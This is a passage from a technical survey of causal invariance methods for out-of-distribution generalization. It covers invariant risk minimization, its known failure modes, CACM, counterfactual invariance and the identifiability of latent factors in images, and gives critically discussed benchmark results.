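3. Report as causes only the features that appear in all the remaining subsets.

The earlier chain X1 → Y → X2 shows why the last step is needed. Suppose every noise term has variance 1 at the first hospital. At the second hospital, the variance of X1, the variance of the noise in X2, or both are 4.

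| Features used | Only X1 changes | Only X2's noise changes | Both change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Fails (variance of Y is 2, then 5) | Passes | Fails |
| X1 | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| X2 | Fails (weight 0.67, then 0.83) | Fails (0.67, then 0.33) | Fails (0.67, then 0.56) |
| X1 and X2 | Passes (weights 0.5 and 0.5 in both) | Fails | Fails |
| Reported causes | X1 | None | X1 |

In the first column, the pair X1 and X2 passes although X2 is an effect of Y, because nothing has disturbed the way X2 arises. The method removes X2 by keeping only the features common to all passing subsets. In the second column, the empty set passes, so the method reports no causes. It also reports none whenever there is only a single environment, because the empty set then always passes.

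If each test wrongly rejects a valid subset at most 5% of the time, the probability that every reported feature is a real cause is at least 95%. This is because the true set of causes passes its own test with at least 95% probability, and when it does, the features common to all passing subsets must lie inside it. Mistakes about other subsets can then leave real causes off the list but can't add false ones. The guarantee doesn't require knowing which variables changed between environments, as long as the changes did not act on Y itself.

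Peters and colleagues prove that, in linear models with Gaussian noise, intervening on every variable other than Y, one at a time, is enough to find all the causes of Y. They also show that an analyst with data from only one source can split it into artificial environments, provided the splitting variable is not an effect of Y. If Y is a disease, for example, the analyst could split patients by year of birth but not by later symptoms, which are effects of the disease.

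### Invariant risk minimization

Twenty features already have more than a million subsets, and for images no subset of the pixels is the right answer, since a shape is a function of many pixels. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore replace the choice of columns with a learned function Φ that turns the input into features. A classifier w then turns the features into a prediction. Their method, *invariant risk minimization* (IRM), solves

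min over Φ and w of Σₑ Rᵉ(w∘Φ), subject to w ∈ arg min_v Rᵉ(v∘Φ) for every environment e

where Rᵉ is the average loss in environment e. The problem has two levels. The outer one looks for features and a classifier with low total loss. The inner one requires that nobody could do better in any single environment by training a separate classifier on the same features. For squared error and for the usual classification loss, this amounts to requiring that the average label for a given value of the features is the same in every environment where that value occurs.

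IRM's condition is weaker than that of invariant causal prediction, which compares whole error distributions. Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate the difference with a version of the chain in which X1 and the noise in Y each have variance 10 in one environment and 20 in the other, while the noise in X2 has variance 1 in both. Even the correct set, X1 alone, fails invariant causal prediction's test, because its errors are larger in the second environment. It satisfies IRM because its coefficient is 1 in both environments.

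Solving the two-level problem directly is hard, since checking the constraint means training another classifier for each environment. The practical version, IRMv1, lets Φ output the prediction itself and fixes the classifier as multiplication by w = 1. It then minimizes

Σₑ [Rᵉ(Φ) + λ · (derivative of Rᵉ(w·Φ) with respect to w, at w = 1)²]

The derivative shows whether scaling all the predictions up or down slightly would reduce the loss in that environment. If it would, w = 1 is not the best classifier there, and the penalty is positive. Setting λ to 0 gives ERM.

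In the example with two values of σ², let Φ = a·X1 + b·X2. Apart from a constant factor, the derivative is

σ²[(a + b)² + b² − (a + b) − b] + b²

This is zero at both σ² = 10 and σ² = 20 only if the bracket and b² are both zero. So b = 0, and a is either 0 or 1. The penalty leaves only the causal predictor X1 and the constant 0, and the ordinary loss term then rules out the constant.

Two environments suffice here because only one feature is unstable. For linear models in general, Arjovsky and colleagues prove that invariance across the training environments extends to all environments if their number exceeds

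d − r + d/r

where d is the number of input dimensions and r the number of independent dimensions that Φ keeps. The environments must also differ from one another in enough directions. With ten stable and ten unstable features, and a Φ that keeps the ten stable ones, the theorem requires more than 12 environments. In simulations of that size, IRM estimated the weights more accurately than ERM from only three environments, usually by orders of magnitude. Arjovsky and colleagues call their theorem pessimistic for this reason. They tried to extend it to nonlinear models and could not.

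### Colored MNIST

To test IRM on images, Arjovsky and colleagues built a dataset in which they controlled how reliable each feature was:

1. Take the MNIST digits and label 0–4 as class 0 and 5–9 as class 1.
2. Flip each label with probability 25%. The result is the final label, so a perfect reader of digits is right 75% of the time.
3. Give each image a colour that matches its final label, red for class 1 and green for class 0, except in a fixed share of cases. The share is 20% in the first training environment, 10% in the second and 90% in the test environment.

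Colour therefore predicts the label better than shape in both training environments, with 80% and 90% accuracy against 75%. In the test environment, colour is anticorrelated with the label, so a classifier that relies on colour alone as it did in training is right 10% of the time.

The label noise matters as much as the colours because it makes shape a weaker signal than colour, so a network minimizes its training error by relying more on colour. Without the noise, the network could classify every training image correctly by shape, and colour would add nothing.

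| Method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on grayscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible using shape alone | 75% | 75% |

A classifier that used only colour would be about 85% accurate in training and 10% in testing. ERM's slightly higher figures suggest that the network memorized some of the noisy labels and used shape a little. IRM comes within about six percentage points of the grayscale model, which receives no colour information.

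The comparison overstates IRM's advantage, however. According to Kamath and colleagues, the original experiment used IRM settings chosen partly by accuracy in the test environment, but arbitrary settings for ERM. When they reran it with random settings for both and squared error, IRM still clearly beat ERM in the test environment. But when they selected an IRM model by its training objective, as someone without test labels would have to, it did notably worse there than always answering 0, the midpoint between the two classes.

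### Too few environments

Colored MNIST has two training environments and one unstable feature. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) shows how the number of environments required for IRM to work depends on the number of unstable features. In the paper's model, the label determines the average of some stable features, whose distribution given the label is the same in every environment, and of d_e unstable ones, whose averages differ between environments. If everything is linear, IRM finds the best stable predictor when there are more than d_e environments, but its solution uses unstable features when there are d_e or fewer.

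The reason is that unstable features can be combined into a feature that looks stable. Suppose cow pictures average 2 for grass and 1 for brightness in one country, and 1 for grass and 2 for brightness in another. The averages for camel pictures are the negatives of these, and every score has independent noise of variance 1. Each score's relation to the label differs between the countries, but the sum of the scores averages 3 for cows and −3 for camels in both, so the best classifier based on the sum is also the same in both. The sum therefore satisfies IRM's constraint exactly, and its sign identifies 98% of the animals correctly. In a third country, where cows average −1 on both scores and camels average 1, the same rule is right 8% of the time.

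IRM will also add such a combination to the stable features, since doing so lowers the training loss. Rosenfeld and colleagues even find cases where a predictor built entirely from unstable features satisfies the constraint and has a lower error than the best stable one. Each additional environment adds one equation that the combinations must satisfy, and they are ruled out only when the equations outnumber the unstable features. Photographs vary in plants, weather, lighting and cameras, so a researcher would rarely have that many environments.

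More environments do not necessarily help nonlinear models. Rosenfeld and colleagues draw a large ball around each training environment in the space of unstable features. They then construct a predictor that uses only stable features inside the balls and behaves like ERM outside them. Nearly all training examples lie inside, so the IRM penalty is tiny. With 100 unstable features and one choice of radius, at most about four in a million training examples lie outside. But nearly all examples from a sufficiently distant environment lie outside, and if the unstable correlations reverse there, the error can exceed 97%.

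The proof shows that a bad solution exists and scores well, but not that training a network would find it. Kamath and colleagues note that the construction relies on environments that barely overlap, so the features can in effect memorize them. Still, the result rules out any general guarantee for IRMv1 like the one the linear theorem gives.

### Errors that cancel in the penalty

The IRMv1 penalty has a separate weakness that adding environments may not fix. Full IRM requires the average label to match across environments at every value of the features. The penalty measures only one number per environment, the effect of scaling all the predictions together. A predictor can therefore avoid the penalty by being overconfident on some inputs and underconfident on others.

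Kamath and colleagues show this with a two-bit version of Colored MNIST, with one bit for shape, one for colour, and labels of −1 and +1. Shape matches the label in 90% of cases in every environment. Colour matches it in 80% of cases in one training environment and 75% in the other, so this time shape is the better signal. For cases where shape indicates +1, the table compares the outputs with the actual average label in each environment. The last column gives the squared-error loss when colour matches the label in only 10% of cases.

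| | Colour agrees with shape | Colour disagrees | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average label, first environment | 0.95 | 0.38 | |
| Average label, second environment | 0.93 | 0.50 | |
| ERM | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.28 |
| Full IRM | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 |
| IRM with the scaling test only | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.38 |

The output of the predictor in the last row is slightly too high when colour agrees with shape, which is common, and much too low when it disagrees, which is rarer. The two errors cancel exactly in both environments when weighted by how often each case occurs and by the size of the output. This predictor depends on colour more than the ERM predictor does and has the highest test loss of the three. Adding training environments does not change this as long as colour disagrees with the label in fewer than 28% of cases in each.

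Neural networks trained on a matching version of Colored MNIST did better than this calculation predicts. IRMv1 lost its advantage over ERM but still did about as well. The scaling test does pick the right predictor in the original Colored MNIST, where the shape signal is weaker, which may be why the problem went unnoticed at first.

### How much data IRM needs

All of these results assume unlimited data from each environment. In a finite sample, chance makes every correlation differ slightly between environments, so exact invariance usually no longer holds. Kamath and colleagues show that shifting the parameters of three environments by at most 0.005 is enough to make the exact version of the scaling test return the constant 0. A finite λ allows for small differences, but they know of no principled way to choose it.

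Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, allow the penalty to be as large as ε instead of zero. For linear and polynomial models, the solution then lies within a distance of about √ε from the ideal one, given a number of examples that grows as 1/ε². Halving the distance therefore takes up to 16 times as much data. The result also requires on the order of nᵖ environments for n input dimensions and polynomials of degree p.

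The causal graph determines whether invariant risk minimization (IRM) is worth using instead of empirical risk minimization (ERM). Under covariate shift, where P(label | image) is the same in every environment, the two methods approach the same solution and need similar amounts of data. If some features are effects of the label, or share a hidden cause with it, ERM stays biased no matter how much data it has, while IRM can approach the stable predictor.

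Ahuja and colleagues checked this with variants of Colored MNIST that produce the link between colour and label in different ways. In one, they selected images so that colour and label usually matched, and added no label noise. Shape therefore determined the label completely, and IRM and ERM performed about equally. In another, a confounder linked colour and label, and test error was 45% for IRM and 70% for ERM. This is a large improvement, but 45% is still hardly better than guessing, even though the problem was built to suit IRM.

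### Benchmarks and natural environments

IRM was one of the eight specialized methods that did not clearly beat well-tuned ERM in DomainBed, a 2020 comparison by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz. ERM's average accuracy was 67.0% when they chose each method's settings on held-out data from the training domains, but 63.8% when they chose them by leaving out one training domain at a time and testing on it. On Colored MNIST, where the score averages over all three choices of test environment, ERM's accuracy fell from 52.0% to 34.2%. They concluded that any proposed method should include a rule for selecting models.

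That comparison is now six years old, but later work has not overturned it for natural shifts. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, 2026) describes IRM's usefulness for text as still debated. It reports that IRM had no consistent advantage on WILDS, a benchmark of naturally occurring shifts. For sentence pairs, IRM helped little when the environments were genres of writing, and more when researchers built environments that differed in a known bias.

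The theory suggests why. A constructed benchmark usually varies one shortcut across two environments, which is enough environments by Rosenfeld and colleagues' count. Natural environments differ in many ways at once, and there are seldom enough of them to rule out every combination of unstable features. Kostin and colleagues gave a similar explanation for ERM's good results on realistic benchmarks.

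### Shortcuts in text

Grunenwald and colleagues also provide recent evidence for IRM from their own experiments. They used three text collections, in which the task was to tell helpful book reviews from unhelpful ones, sort news articles by topic, or tell thriller plots from romances. In each collection, they created shortcuts produced by the label, by a confounder, and by selection. When the label produced the shortcut, for example, they inserted a word such as "moon" or "sun" before common words like "the". The inserted word matched the label in 70% of cases in one training environment, 90% in the other, and never in the test data.

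IRM beat ERM in all nine tests with a reversed shortcut, by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points. The largest gain was on film plots with inserted words, where ERM scored 14.7% and IRM 72.8%. On data that resembled the training set, IRM scored 2.2 to 11.7 points lower than ERM because it ignores a feature that still works there.

Selection gave IRM an advantage here, unlike in Ahuja and colleagues' digit experiments, probably because the text classifier could not determine the label perfectly from the content, so the shortcut supplied extra information. Label noise has a similar effect. In a search over penalty weights, ERM scored 80.7% on reversed news articles with inserted words when the labels had no noise, and IRM scored 73.3% at the weight used in the main experiments. With 25% noise, ERM fell to 30.9%, while IRM reached 80.5%.

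Grunenwald and colleagues chose the penalty weight in this search by accuracy on reversed data, which a user would not have. In their table of results, ERM has the higher accuracy under confounding at every noise level and penalty weight, although they write that IRM consistently won. The gains under confounding in the main experiments therefore need confirmation, while those with inserted words and selection are much more consistent.

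A second set of experiments used a shortcut found in real writing, the association between gender and profession. Grunenwald and colleagues took biographies from *Bias in Bios*, which are labelled by profession and gender, and paired male-dominated professions with female-dominated ones. They sampled the biographies so that gender matched the usual association in 99% of cases in one training environment, 80% in the other, and none in the test set. They also added 25% label noise. Across ten pairs, average accuracy rose from 43.35% with ERM to 78.78% with IRM. The gains were larger when the two professions were similar, since their biographies offer fewer other clues. For attorneys and paralegals, however, IRM raised accuracy from 8.4% to 47.1%, which is still below chance.

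The last experiment shows that a large penalty can make a classifier less sensitive to a misleading cue but lower its overall accuracy. The researchers added "Morgan Freeman" to 5% of film reviews, mostly positive ones, and "Adam Sandler" mostly to negative ones. A misleading name reduced ERM's accuracy by 18.6 points compared with the unaltered reviews. A moderate penalty reduced this drop to 14.6 points and slightly improved overall accuracy, from 73.9% to 74.5%. A penalty ten times as large reduced the drop to 4.9 points but lowered overall accuracy to 70.4%.

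These experiments trained only a linear classifier on top of a fixed language network, so they say little about IRM in networks trained from end to end, where Rosenfeld and colleagues' nonlinear problem could arise. They also kept the class proportions constant. If the label causes the text or image and the proportions change, IRM may reject a perfectly dependable feature. The sign of disease in the screening example is such a feature: with the hospital and the screening programme as training environments, no single classifier based on it is optimal in both. (Other independence constraints suit other graphs.)

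### Stable features that predict little

A method could find only stable features and still give a poor classifier. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that predicting from no features is invariant. Or suppose every environment has 100 cows and 100 camels, and horns are visible on 30 of the cows and none of the camels. The relation between horns and the label is the same everywhere, but a classifier that uses only horns is right 65% of the time. Having four legs also has a stable relation to the label, but it doesn't help tell the two animals apart.

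The usual way to describe the difference is by *sufficiency* and *necessity*. A feature is sufficient if adding it would bring about the label, and necessary if the label would not occur without it. Among these animals, horns are enough to indicate a cow but many cows lack them, while an animal needs four legs to look like a normal cow but so does a camel. A common measure combines the two criteria:

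PNS = P(the label would be "cow" with the feature, and would not be "cow" without it)

If adding the feature never turns a "cow" into something else, the feature's probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS) equals P(cow | do(feature present)) − P(cow | do(feature absent)). For images, "cow" must mean the label an annotator would give, since painting horns on a camel does not change the animal. If annotators see cows in 60% of pictures after horns are edited in and 50% after they are edited out, the PNS of horns is 0.1. A feature can be invariant across environments however low its PNS is.

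A stable feature can also be informative in the training environments but much less so elsewhere. Kamath and colleagues construct two features, each with values −1, 0 and 1, such that the average label at a given value of either feature is 0.3 times that value in every environment. Each feature's relation to the label is therefore invariant, but their joint relation to it is not, so IRM can use only one of them. The first feature is 0 in a third of cases in every environment. The second is rarely 0 in the training environments, which makes it the better predictor there, but it is often 0 in some new environments, where it carries little information. IRM selects the second, which has the higher worst-case loss, even though both invariant relations were correctly identified from the training data.

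Criteria based on necessity are meant to exclude such weak features. The criterion in *Causal-Driven Feature Evaluation for Cross-Domain Image Classification*, described earlier, tests only whether a feature is necessary for the model's answer. To test whether it is necessary for the label, someone would have to relabel the edited picture.

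## How the graph decides which independence to enforce

IRM uses one extra piece of information about each training example, the environment it came from. Many datasets record more, such as the colour of a digit, the background behind a bird or the hospital that made a scan. If researchers know that such an attribute should not affect the answer, they can train a network with a penalty for internal features that depend on it. But there are several kinds of dependence, and penalizing the wrong one can make the classifier worse.

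### Three constraints

Write φ for the features that a network computes from an image, Y for the label, A for the recorded attribute and E for the environment. The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of", and a vertical bar means "given". Most methods of this type enforce one of three constraints:

- **Unconditional, φ ⊥ A.** The features have the same distribution whatever the attribute is.
- **Conditional, φ ⊥ A | Y.** Among images with the same label, the features have the same distribution whatever the attribute is.
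- **Invariant label, Y ⊥ E | φ.** The label has the same relation to the features in every environment. This is IRM's constraint.

Many methods use the environment itself as the attribute. Some measure the distance between the feature distributions of, say, two hospitals, often with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), and add it to the training loss. DANN instead trains a second network to predict the hospital from the features, and trains the network that produces the features to make that prediction fail. Applying either technique within each class gives the conditional constraint.

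The unconditional and conditional constraints can conflict. In the earlier table, 45% of pictures show cows on grass, 45% show camels on sand, 5% show cows on sand, and 5% show camels on grass. A classifier that recognizes every animal answers "cow" for 90% of the grass pictures and 10% of the sand pictures, so it violates the unconditional constraint. It satisfies the conditional one because it answers "cow" for every cow and "camel" for every camel on either ground. No classifier whose answers are independent of the ground can be right about more than 60% of these pictures. For example, one that answers "cow" for half of the pictures on each ground must be wrong about at least 40% of them.

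### Reading the constraint from the graph

To find the right constraint, Kaur and colleagues start from what they call a canonical graph:

- core features → label
- core features → image ← attribute ← environment

The core features are the latent causes of the label, such as the animal's shape. The graph leaves open how the attribute and the label are related. An ideal classifier would use the core features alone, so a penalty should demand only those independences that the core features themselves satisfy. We can find these by d-separation, tracing each path from the core features to the attribute. The path through the image is blocked because the image is a collider, which leaves one other path at most:

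- **The label causes the attribute** (core features → label → attribute). This is a chain, and knowing the label blocks it. The conditional constraint is right.
- **A confounder links them** (core features → label ← confounder → attribute). The label is a collider, so the path is blocked until someone conditions on the label. The unconditional constraint is right.
- **Selection links them** (core features → label → selected ← attribute). Every example in the dataset was selected, which opens the collider, but knowing the label blocks the path again. The conditional constraint is right.
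- **They are independent.** There is no other path, so both constraints hold.

The confounded case is the least intuitive. Suppose shoppers mark a product review as helpful if it is well written or if they are generous voters, and that each is true of half of all reviews, independently. Suppose the generous voters are book buyers, who write all of the positive reviews and none of the negative ones. Writing quality is then unrelated to sentiment overall. Among the helpful reviews, however, only half of the positive ones are well written, while all of the negative ones are, because they had no generous voters. A conditional penalty on sentiment would therefore push the network to discard writing quality, the feature it should use.

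Kaur and colleagues prove that no fixed constraint works for all of these graphs. They first show that a robust predictor must satisfy every independence that the core features satisfy. If a predictor violates one, its loss changes under some shift in the relation between attribute and label. If an algorithm always enforces the same constraint, changing how the attribute and the label are linked, for instance from label-caused to confounded, can make the core features satisfy a different constraint instead. The algorithm doesn't enforce the new constraint, so its predictor is not robust on a dataset with the new link.

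This argument is convincing for the unconditional and conditional constraints, but less so for IRM's. In the canonical graph, only selection can break Y ⊥ E | φ for the core features. Kaur and colleagues also assume that P(label | core features) is the same in every environment, so IRM's constraint holds in all four cases. Rosenfeld and colleagues found that its weakness is that unstable features can also satisfy it when there are few environments.

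The theorem also depends on the direction of the arrow from the core features to the label. In an appendix, Kaur and colleagues reverse this arrow, as when someone writes a digit that a form prescribes. The confounded path becomes core features ← label ← confounder → attribute, and conditioning on the label now blocks it.

| Relation between attribute and label | Core features cause the label | Label causes the core features |
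|---|---|---|
| Label causes attribute | Conditional | Conditional |
| Confounder | Unconditional | Conditional |
| Selection | Conditional | Conditional |
| Independent | Either | Either |

Someone who knows that the label causes the image can therefore use the conditional constraint without knowing why the attribute is associated with the label. If the core features differ between environments, as when one hospital sees more women, every constraint in the table must also condition on the environment.

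### Colour, rotation and birds

Kaur and colleagues turned this into a training method, Causally Adaptive Constraint Minimization (CACM). The user states how each attribute relates to the label, and the program adds the matching MMD penalties to the ordinary loss. They tested it on Colored MNIST, on rotated digits, and on digits that were both coloured and rotated. The colours and label noise followed the original Colored MNIST, so a classifier that recognised every shape correctly would again score 75%. The rotation angles were 15° and 60° in training and 90° in the test.

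| Method | Colour shifts | Rotation shifts | Both shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 30.9% | 61.9% | 25.2% |
| IRM | 50.0% | 61.2% | 39.6% |
| CACM | 70.4% | 62.4% | 54.1% |

When both attributes shifted, CACM was the only one of 16 methods to exceed the 50% expected from guessing between two classes, though not by much. When only rotation shifted, all 16 scored between 60.6% and 62.5%, so the choice of constraint hardly mattered.

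Much of CACM's gain on colour probably comes from receiving the colour of every training image, while the other methods received only the environment. Red and green are about equally common in both training environments, so a network that relies entirely on colour satisfies φ ⊥ E. Three methods that enforce this constraint scored between 20.7% and 29.7%, no better than ERM. All the methods were also tuned on data that resembled the test set, which a real user would not have.

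Waterbirds gives a fairer comparison, because all the methods were given the background. On the worst of the four combinations of bird and background, CACM's accuracy was 84.5%, compared with 78.5% for the next best method, DANN, and 66.0% for ERM. When Kaur and colleagues darkened half of the training pictures and added rain to all the test pictures, accuracy fell to 70.5% for CACM, 64.7% for the best of the other methods and 37.0% for ERM. CACM did best in both tests, but these results don't isolate the effect of the constraint. C-MMD enforces the same conditional constraint on the background and reached only 77.0% on the original pictures, slightly less than DANN, whose unconditional constraint is wrong for this graph.

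A cleaner test used small NORB, a set of photographs of toys in five categories. Lighting went with the category in training but not in the test, and the researchers changed only the constraint:

| Constraint on lighting | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (ERM) | 65.5% |
| Unconditional | 72.7% |
| Given the environment | 76.2% |
| Given the label | 79.7% |
| Given the label and the environment | 85.4% |

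The graph implies the last constraint, because the environments contained different toys. Even the wrong constraints beat ERM when well tuned. But as the penalty grew, accuracy with the constraint that ignored the label fell below 40%, while accuracy with the correct constraint changed little.

All of these image tests used attributes that were either independent of the label or caused by it. Conditioning on the label and environment is valid in both cases, so although the tests show that a wrong constraint hurts performance, they don't require an algorithm to switch between constraints. A small test on artificial data did require switching. As the theory predicts, the conditional constraint did better when the label caused the attribute or selection linked them, and the unconditional one did better when a confounder linked them.

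### Counterfactual invariance

The constraints so far concern whole distributions, but a user may care about single cases. Replacing one actor's name with another in a film review should not change the predicted rating of that review. Veitch and colleagues call a predictor f *counterfactually invariant* to an attribute Z if

f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′

where X(z) is the input that would have arisen if Z had been z and everything else had stayed the same.

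Nobody can check this condition directly, because ordinary datasets contain only one version of each review. Veitch and colleagues therefore derive its *signature*, an independence that every invariant predictor must satisfy. If the label causes the text, the signature is f(X) ⊥ Z | Y. If the text causes the label and a confounder links the label to Z, it is f(X) ⊥ Z. If the text causes the label and selection links the label to Z, it is again f(X) ⊥ Z | Y, provided that the parts of the text affected by Z add nothing to the prediction once Z and the rest of the text are known. This agrees with the table above. Unlike IRM, the method needs only one environment, but it also needs a record of Z or a stand-in for it.

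When Z is a protected attribute such as sex or race, the unconditional independence is the fairness criterion known as *demographic parity*, and the conditional one is *equalized odds*. Which of them follows from counterfactual invariance therefore depends on the causal graph, although Veitch and colleagues leave open whether a graph should determine an ethical choice.

Their experiments used the language model BERT. In one, they marked the words "the" and "a" in clothing reviews so that the marks correlated with the star rating, then switched the marks and counted changed predictions. Reviewers write the text to explain their rating, so the conditional penalty is the right one. It reduced the share of changed predictions to 1.4%, compared with 2.8% at best for the unconditional penalty, which also lowered accuracy. In another test where the label caused the text, the unconditional penalty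 made the model more sensitive to swapped adjectives than it was with no penalty. On the MultiNLI sentence pairs, whose annotators wrote text to fit a label, the conditional penalty greatly improved accuracy on the worst-performing group, while the unconditional penalty did not help.

A classifier can satisfy the signature without being invariant. Suppose half of all pictures, chosen at random, have a black border, and a classifier answers "cow" for grass with a border and for sand without one. Its answers are independent of the ground, both overall and within each class, yet replacing grass with sand changes every answer. The training loss would rule out this classifier, but a more accurate one could have the same flaw. *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (Fawkes and Evans, 2023) proves that for yes/no predictors, no set of independences limits how often an intervention changes the answer.

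They also prove that in almost all models with discrete variables, the only invariant predictors are those that use no variable affected by Z. If Z affects every input, an invariant predictor must be constant. "Almost all" means that exceptions have probability zero if we draw the model's probabilities at random from a continuous distribution. Photographs are far from random in this sense, since changing the background leaves most of the animal's pixels unchanged. The theorem therefore doesn't show that useful invariance is impossible for images, but it is a good reason to test a trained classifier on edited inputs.

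### When invariance gives robustness

Veitch and colleagues consider shifts at deployment that change only the confounding or selection linking the label to Z, while the causal relations and class proportions stay the same. They prove that if the label causes the text, the invariant predictor with the lowest training loss is also the best invariant predictor after the shift. If the text causes the label, the proof needs further conditions. The link between label and attribute must be purely spurious, meaning that once Z is known, only the part of the text that Z does not affect helps predict the label. If there is a confounder, its effect on the label must also add to the effect of the text. If the two effects interact, the relation between text and label can change between domains.

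A predictor that is not invariant may still outperform the best invariant one. For example, an enthusiastic reviewer may write a longer and more detailed review, which readers find more helpful. Because sentiment affects length, a helpfulness predictor that is invariant to sentiment must ignore length, even though length predicts helpfulness in every domain. Counterfactual invariance gives the smallest worst-case loss only under additional conditions, which rule out useful features like length.

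*A Causal Framework to Unify Common Domain Generalization Approaches* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives conditions under which an invariant image classifier is optimal in a new domain. The classifier must have the lowest possible loss in training, and every combination of core features in the new domain must have occurred in the training domain. A classifier can therefore ignore the background and still fail on a breed of cow missing from the training images.

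### When the graph is unknown or wrong

The statistical tests mentioned earlier, which can sometimes show how an attribute is related to the label, follow from the same graphs. Independence between the two is easy to test. If they are dependent, Kaur and colleagues give two further tests:

1. If the label is independent of the environment given the attribute, selection links the label and the attribute.
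2. Otherwise, if the image is independent of the environment given the attribute and the label, the label causes the attribute. If it is not, there is a confounder.

The second test works because a confounder makes both the label and the attribute colliders, so conditioning on them opens a path from the environment to the core features. These tests assume that the dataset records every relevant attribute, that all the dependent attributes are of the same type and that the core features have the same distribution in every environment. If any of these assumptions fails, a person has to decide which independence to enforce. For Camelyon17, a collection of tissue slides labelled for tumours, Kaur and colleagues treat the hospital as independent of the label, because hospitals differ in how they stain and scan the slides.

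Mistakes in this step can remove most of the benefit. On small NORB with shifts in both lighting and camera angle, CACM scored 69.6%. Swapping the two attributes' roles lowered its score to 65.1%, close to ERM's 64.0%. *Abduction-Deduction Entanglement* (2026) argues that such mismatches between assumed and real structure partly explain why specialized methods don't consistently beat ERM, and proposes a different kind of invariance that needs no further structural assumptions.

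Other recent methods fix the direction of the arrow in advance. In *Measure-Theoretic Anti-Causal Representation Learning*, Behnam and Wang (2025) assume that the label and the environment both cause the image. Their method, ACIA, learns one set of features that retains information about the environment, then computes from it a second set that should satisfy φ ⊥ E | Y. ACIA doesn't need a full graph, but the anticausal arrow is itself a structural assumption, even though they describe the method as free of explicit causal structure. If that assumption holds, the conditional constraint is right by the table above. The penalty as written is weaker than the constraint because it averages the features over all the labels before comparing environments, so opposite differences in two classes can cancel.

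ACIA scored 84.4% on Camelyon17, against 65.5% for the best of ten other methods. The ten did not include ERM, and three of them scored 41% or less on this two-class task, which suggests poor tuning. If the hospital is independent of the label, as Kaur and colleagues believe, both constraints are valid on Camelyon17, so it is also a weak test of the anticausal assumption.

Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, try to avoid choosing a graph. Their method, SaCRL, considers three graphs, each paired with one of the three constraints on the environment. During training, it measures how badly the current features violate each constraint and gives the most weight to the one they violate least. The idea is that predictive features can satisfy only the true graph's constraint. On artificial data from three environments, SaCRL picked the right graph in at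 least 89% of runs with 2,000 examples. With two environments, the figure fell to 71.5% for one of the graphs.

Colored MNIST does not fit this idea. The digits' shapes have the same joint distribution with the label in both training environments, so shape satisfies all three constraints, and the method would have no basis for choosing among them if the network used only shape. Behnam and Wang nevertheless report that SaCRL chose the anticausal graph in 92% of runs. SaCRL's test accuracy was 45.2%, compared with 27.2% for ERM and 10.3% for a method that always enforces the anticausal constraint. SaCRL clearly improved on ERM but still did worse than guessing, even though Behnam and Wang chose the penalty weight by accuracy in the test domain.

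On PACS, which contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven categories, SaCRL chose the anticausal graph when the test domain was paintings or sketches and a different graph when it was photographs or cartoons. None of the three constraints held exactly in any of these cases, and Behnam and Wang describe the chosen graph as the closest available structure, not an identified one. With a fixed pretrained network, SaCRL beat ERM by 2.1 to 4.4 percentage points on average on PACS and two other image benchmarks. With the whole network retrained, SaCRL scored 95.0% on the PACS photographs and ERM scored 95.1%.

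## Whether latent factors can be recovered from images

CACM could penalize dependence on colour because someone had recorded the colour of every digit. Most image collections record only a label and perhaps where each picture was taken. The factors in the causal graph, such as shape, background and lighting, are latent, so a network must infer both the factors and their values from the pixels. The factors are *identifiable* if the data and the assumptions allow only one answer, up to harmless relabelling, and they generally are not identifiable from images alone.

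### Two factors and a rotation

Suppose a program draws pictures of cows from two numbers, the horn length z₁ and the greenness of the ground z₂. It picks each number independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, where 0 stands for the average, and a rendering function turns the pair into an image. Now define two other numbers:

- u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2
- u₂ = (z₂ − z₁)/√2

u₁ and u₂ each have variance (1 + 1)/2 = 1, and their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0, so they are also independent and normal. They are z₁ and z₂ with the axes turned by 45°. A second program could pick u₁ and u₂, convert them back to z₁ and z₂, and apply the same rendering function. Both programs produce the same images equally often, so no number of images can show which program made them.

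The two programs behave differently under intervention. In a picture with average horns and average ground, all four numbers are 0. Setting "the first factor" to 2 in the original program raises horn length to 2 and leaves the ground unchanged. In the rotated program, it raises both horn length and greenness to 1.41. An intervention on "the first factor" therefore has no fixed meaning unless something besides the images determines which factors are real. A classifier that used only u₁ would rely on grass as much as on horns.

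Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that the problem also affects distributions less symmetric than the normal. For any two or more independent factors with a probability density, infinitely many transformations make every new factor depend on every old one but leave the joint distribution unchanged. One way to build such a transformation is to convert each factor to a normal variable by matching percentiles, rotate the variables together, and convert them back. The theorem covers only independent factors, though Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result for dependent ones.

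Real images may still have some structure that a well-chosen model can exploit. To test whether existing methods exploit such structure, Locatello and colleagues used six of them to train more than 12,000 models on seven datasets of simple scenes with known factors. Each method was a variant of the variational autoencoder (VAE), a network that compresses each image to a few numbers and reconstructs the image from them. Each variant added a penalty intended to make every number follow a single factor. The team ran each method with six penalty strengths and 50 random starting points.

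The choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in how well the models separated the factors. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random seed. Locatello and colleagues could not find a reliable way to recognize a good run without knowing the true factors. Settings chosen on one dataset did at least as well as a random choice in only 59.3% of trials on another. Better separation did not reliably help a later classifier learn from fewer examples, but few of these models separated the factors well, so this is weak evidence against the value of separating them.

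### Using labels and environments

Any method that recovers factors needs extra information, and methods differ in how much they recover. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) distinguishes two standards. In *component-wise* recovery, each learned number is an invertible function of one true factor. The learned numbers can be in any order and on any scale, so horn length in inches and horn length cubed both count. In *block-wise* recovery, a group of learned numbers contains the same information as a group of true factors, but the factors within the group may be mixed together.

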